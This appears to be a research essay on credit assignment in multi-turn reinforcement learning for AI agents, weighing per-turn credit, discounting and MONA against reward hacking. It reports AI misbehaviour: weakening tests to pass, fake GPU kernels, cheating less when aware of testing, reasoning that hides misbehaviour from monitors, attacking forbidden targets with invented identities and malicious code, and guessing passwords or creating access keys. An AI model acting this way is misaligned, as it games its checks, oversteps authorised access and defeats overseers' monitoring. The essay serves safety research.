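In each turn, an agent writes reasoning, takes an action such as a search or an edit, and sees the result. Training often provides a single reward at the end, such as for a correct answer, and there are several ways to divide the credit.

The simplest way to assign credit in a long task is to give every action in the run the same amount. GRPO, a method common in mathematics training, runs the same task several times and compares each run's reward with the group's average. With outcome rewards alone, every action in a successful run gets the same positive credit, including the mistakes. *RTPO* (2026) points out that by the fifth turn, two attempts at the same task may be in very different situations, so comparing their final rewards mixes the quality of the fifth action with the effects of earlier and later ones.

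Per-turn methods try to isolate each action's contribution. *TreeHCA* (2026) defines the value of a situation as the chance that the agent will succeed from there. Like the mathematics methods that reward progress between steps, *TRACE* (2026) credits each tool call with the change in an estimated value. It bases this value on the probability a fixed model assigns to the correct answer given the evidence so far. A search that finds the decisive fact earns positive credit, and a call earns negative credit if the model had the answer before it but not after.

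*VETTA* (2026) assigns credit even more finely, giving each turn a credit and then adjusting it for individual tokens. In one example, an agent in a simulated house had to look at a book under a lamp. It walked to a desk, picked up the book and switched on the lamp, earning 1.494, 2.348 and 1.875 for the three turns. In the last turn, the word "desklamp" received an extra 0.421, for a total of 2.296.

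Assigning credit to individual turns or steps does not usually shorten the planning horizon. In *TreeHCA*, the value of an early turn is the chance of final success, so the outcome still determines that turn's credit. *STEP* (2025) trains on individual steps but takes them only from successful runs, so whether a step enters the training data also depends on the outcome.

Per-turn credit can help an agent learn a hack. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of passing its tests, then weakens them so that it is certain to pass. Per-turn credit assigns the whole increase of 40 percentage points in the estimated chance of success to the edit that weakened the tests, while whole-run credit would spread the reward over every turn. Because the same flawed tests define success, the more precise method identifies the first step of the hack and reinforces it.

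A score like the one in *TRACE* could serve as a one-step reward if training counted only the change in score at the current turn. This reward would resemble MONA's approval, but it would need a known answer instead of an overseer's judgement.

### Discounting turns

*LEAP* (2026), a method for training models to write GPU kernels, discounts credit by turn. If a successful run has T turns, numbered from 0, and an overall credit of A, turn t receives

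γ^(T − t − 1) · A

When a run does better than average, the last turn gets full credit and, with γ = 0.9 and five turns, the first gets 66%. When a run does worse than average, every turn gets the full negative credit. In this example, a first-turn action that leads equally often to a credit of 1 and −1 therefore receives −0.17 on average, which discourages long runs. The outcome still affects the first turn's credit, and a reward hack in the last turn keeps all its credit.

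*GEM* (2025) varied the discount factor γ. A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, had to guess a number between 1 and 50 and was told after each guess whether the answer was higher or lower. Lower values of γ led to fewer guesses and moved the model towards repeatedly halving the range, which needs at most six guesses. The paper notes that this way of saving turns does not work with GRPO, whose users instead adjust the maximum number of turns, which cuts off any run that reaches the limit.

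In this game, discounting improved the behaviour people wanted because a quick answer was also a good one. The reward was correct and the task was short, so the result provides little evidence about reward hacking or about projects where the benefits of early work come hours later.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) examines what outcome training adds on longer tasks. After training, agents completed tasks that the original model failed even with several attempts. Yet the original model assigned the trained agents' individual actions about the same probability as its own. The difference was in whole sequences of actions, where training raised the log probability of the trained agents' successful runs by about 228, compared with 26 for the original model's successful runs.

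Small differences in accuracy per action can greatly change how often an agent completes a long task. An agent with a 90% chance of choosing each of 40 necessary actions correctly completes the task 1.5% of the time. At 99% per action, it succeeds 67% of the time. Training on outcomes can produce such an improvement without teaching the agent any new kind of action.

This finding leaves some hope for short-horizon training. If the right actions already look plausible to the model, an overseer might be able to recognise and approve them one at a time. But many wrong actions look plausible too, and an overseer may not know which ones will cause trouble 30 turns later. To measure how much the hedge reduces performance, researchers would have to train the same agent on the same long tasks with and without credit for later turns, then compare true success rates. Comparing whole-run credit with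 *TreeHCA* or *STEP* would not measure this, since all three use the final outcome.

### Hacks that fit inside one program

Researchers have documented many hacks by models trained to write GPU kernels. In early experiments for *Kevin* (2025), small models copied the reference code they were supposed to replace. The researchers explain that when a model cannot write a correct kernel, hacked ones may be the only attempts that earn a reward, so training strongly reinforces them. They switched to a more capable model, QwQ-32B, but it still optimised the easy operations and left the important ones unchanged. They then gave zero reward to any program that used the existing library's functions.

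*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of hack, including a kernel that the program defines but never runs and one whose result it ignores. To catch them, the researchers used a tool that checks which parts of the code can run and a language model as a judge. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built hacking checks into the training environment. They also changed how training calculates credit for each turn, to correct a statistical bias rather than to shorten the horizon.

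All the hacks described in *Kevin* and the GPT-5 work fit inside one program. If a step is a whole program, these hacks are single-step, and the checks address them in a way that a lower γ could not.

### How laboratories handle hacking in long training tasks

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that cheating earned a reward in about 0.06% of training episodes in a large group of coding environments, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts to cheat were much more common, at roughly 20% of episodes in the environments shared with recent models. Another AI model identified cheating by looking for answers or hidden tests that the agent obtained from outside the task, so a program whose features fail to work together, the usual problem in *SpecBench*, would not count.

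Grader awareness, where a model mentions how its work will be scored when the instructions don't mention scoring, also varied with episode length. At the start of reinforcement learning, it occurred in most of the longer coding episodes. Anthropic does not think most of these cases involve cheating, and a longer episode gives the model more opportunities to mention a grader.

Low rates of observed cheating can be misleading if models behave better when they notice they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in one environment. After peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from a few days' work.

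According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during training, and monitors every training run that uses tools with a system that can alert people to stop the run. In one test, researchers gave agents extremely hard cybersecurity problems and planted an easier target that was off limits. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. However, Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did, which weakens the monitoring.

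The same system card describes a multi-step scheme in simulated cybersecurity challenges run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Astra went after targets on the open internet in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often suspected that the setting was simulated. Its tactics included inventing identities and making useful contributions to a software project to build trust before submitting malicious code. Nobody has shown that training rewarded plans like this one, so a shorter training horizon might not have prevented them.

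Anthropic found a clearer case of training that rewarded an early bad action through a later result. Some computer-use tasks began at a login screen but gave no password. The model could complete these tasks and earn the reward by guessing a common password or creating a new access key. The habit spread to other environments. When Anthropic tested its models on new tasks with a login screen, all of them tried to obtain credentials in every run. Earlier checks had missed such flaws partly because they used less capable models, which did not find the hacks.

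Anthropic responded by auditing all its computer-use environments. About half rewarded hacking or were vulnerable to it, and the company removed these from future training until it could improve them. It also added environments that discourage hacking. Like OpenAI's penalties and monitoring, these remedies correct the tasks and their rewards without changing the planning horizon.

The login tasks would suit a trial of MONA. Farquhar and colleagues advised in 2025 against using it, partly because they saw little serious hacking at the time. Guessing a password is useful only for the steps that follow, so an agent trained one step at a time would have no reason to guess unless the overseer approved. The overseer could probably recognise the guess as unauthorised without knowing how the task would end, but would also have to judge every legitimate click and edit in advance, including ones whose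 value becomes clear only hours later.
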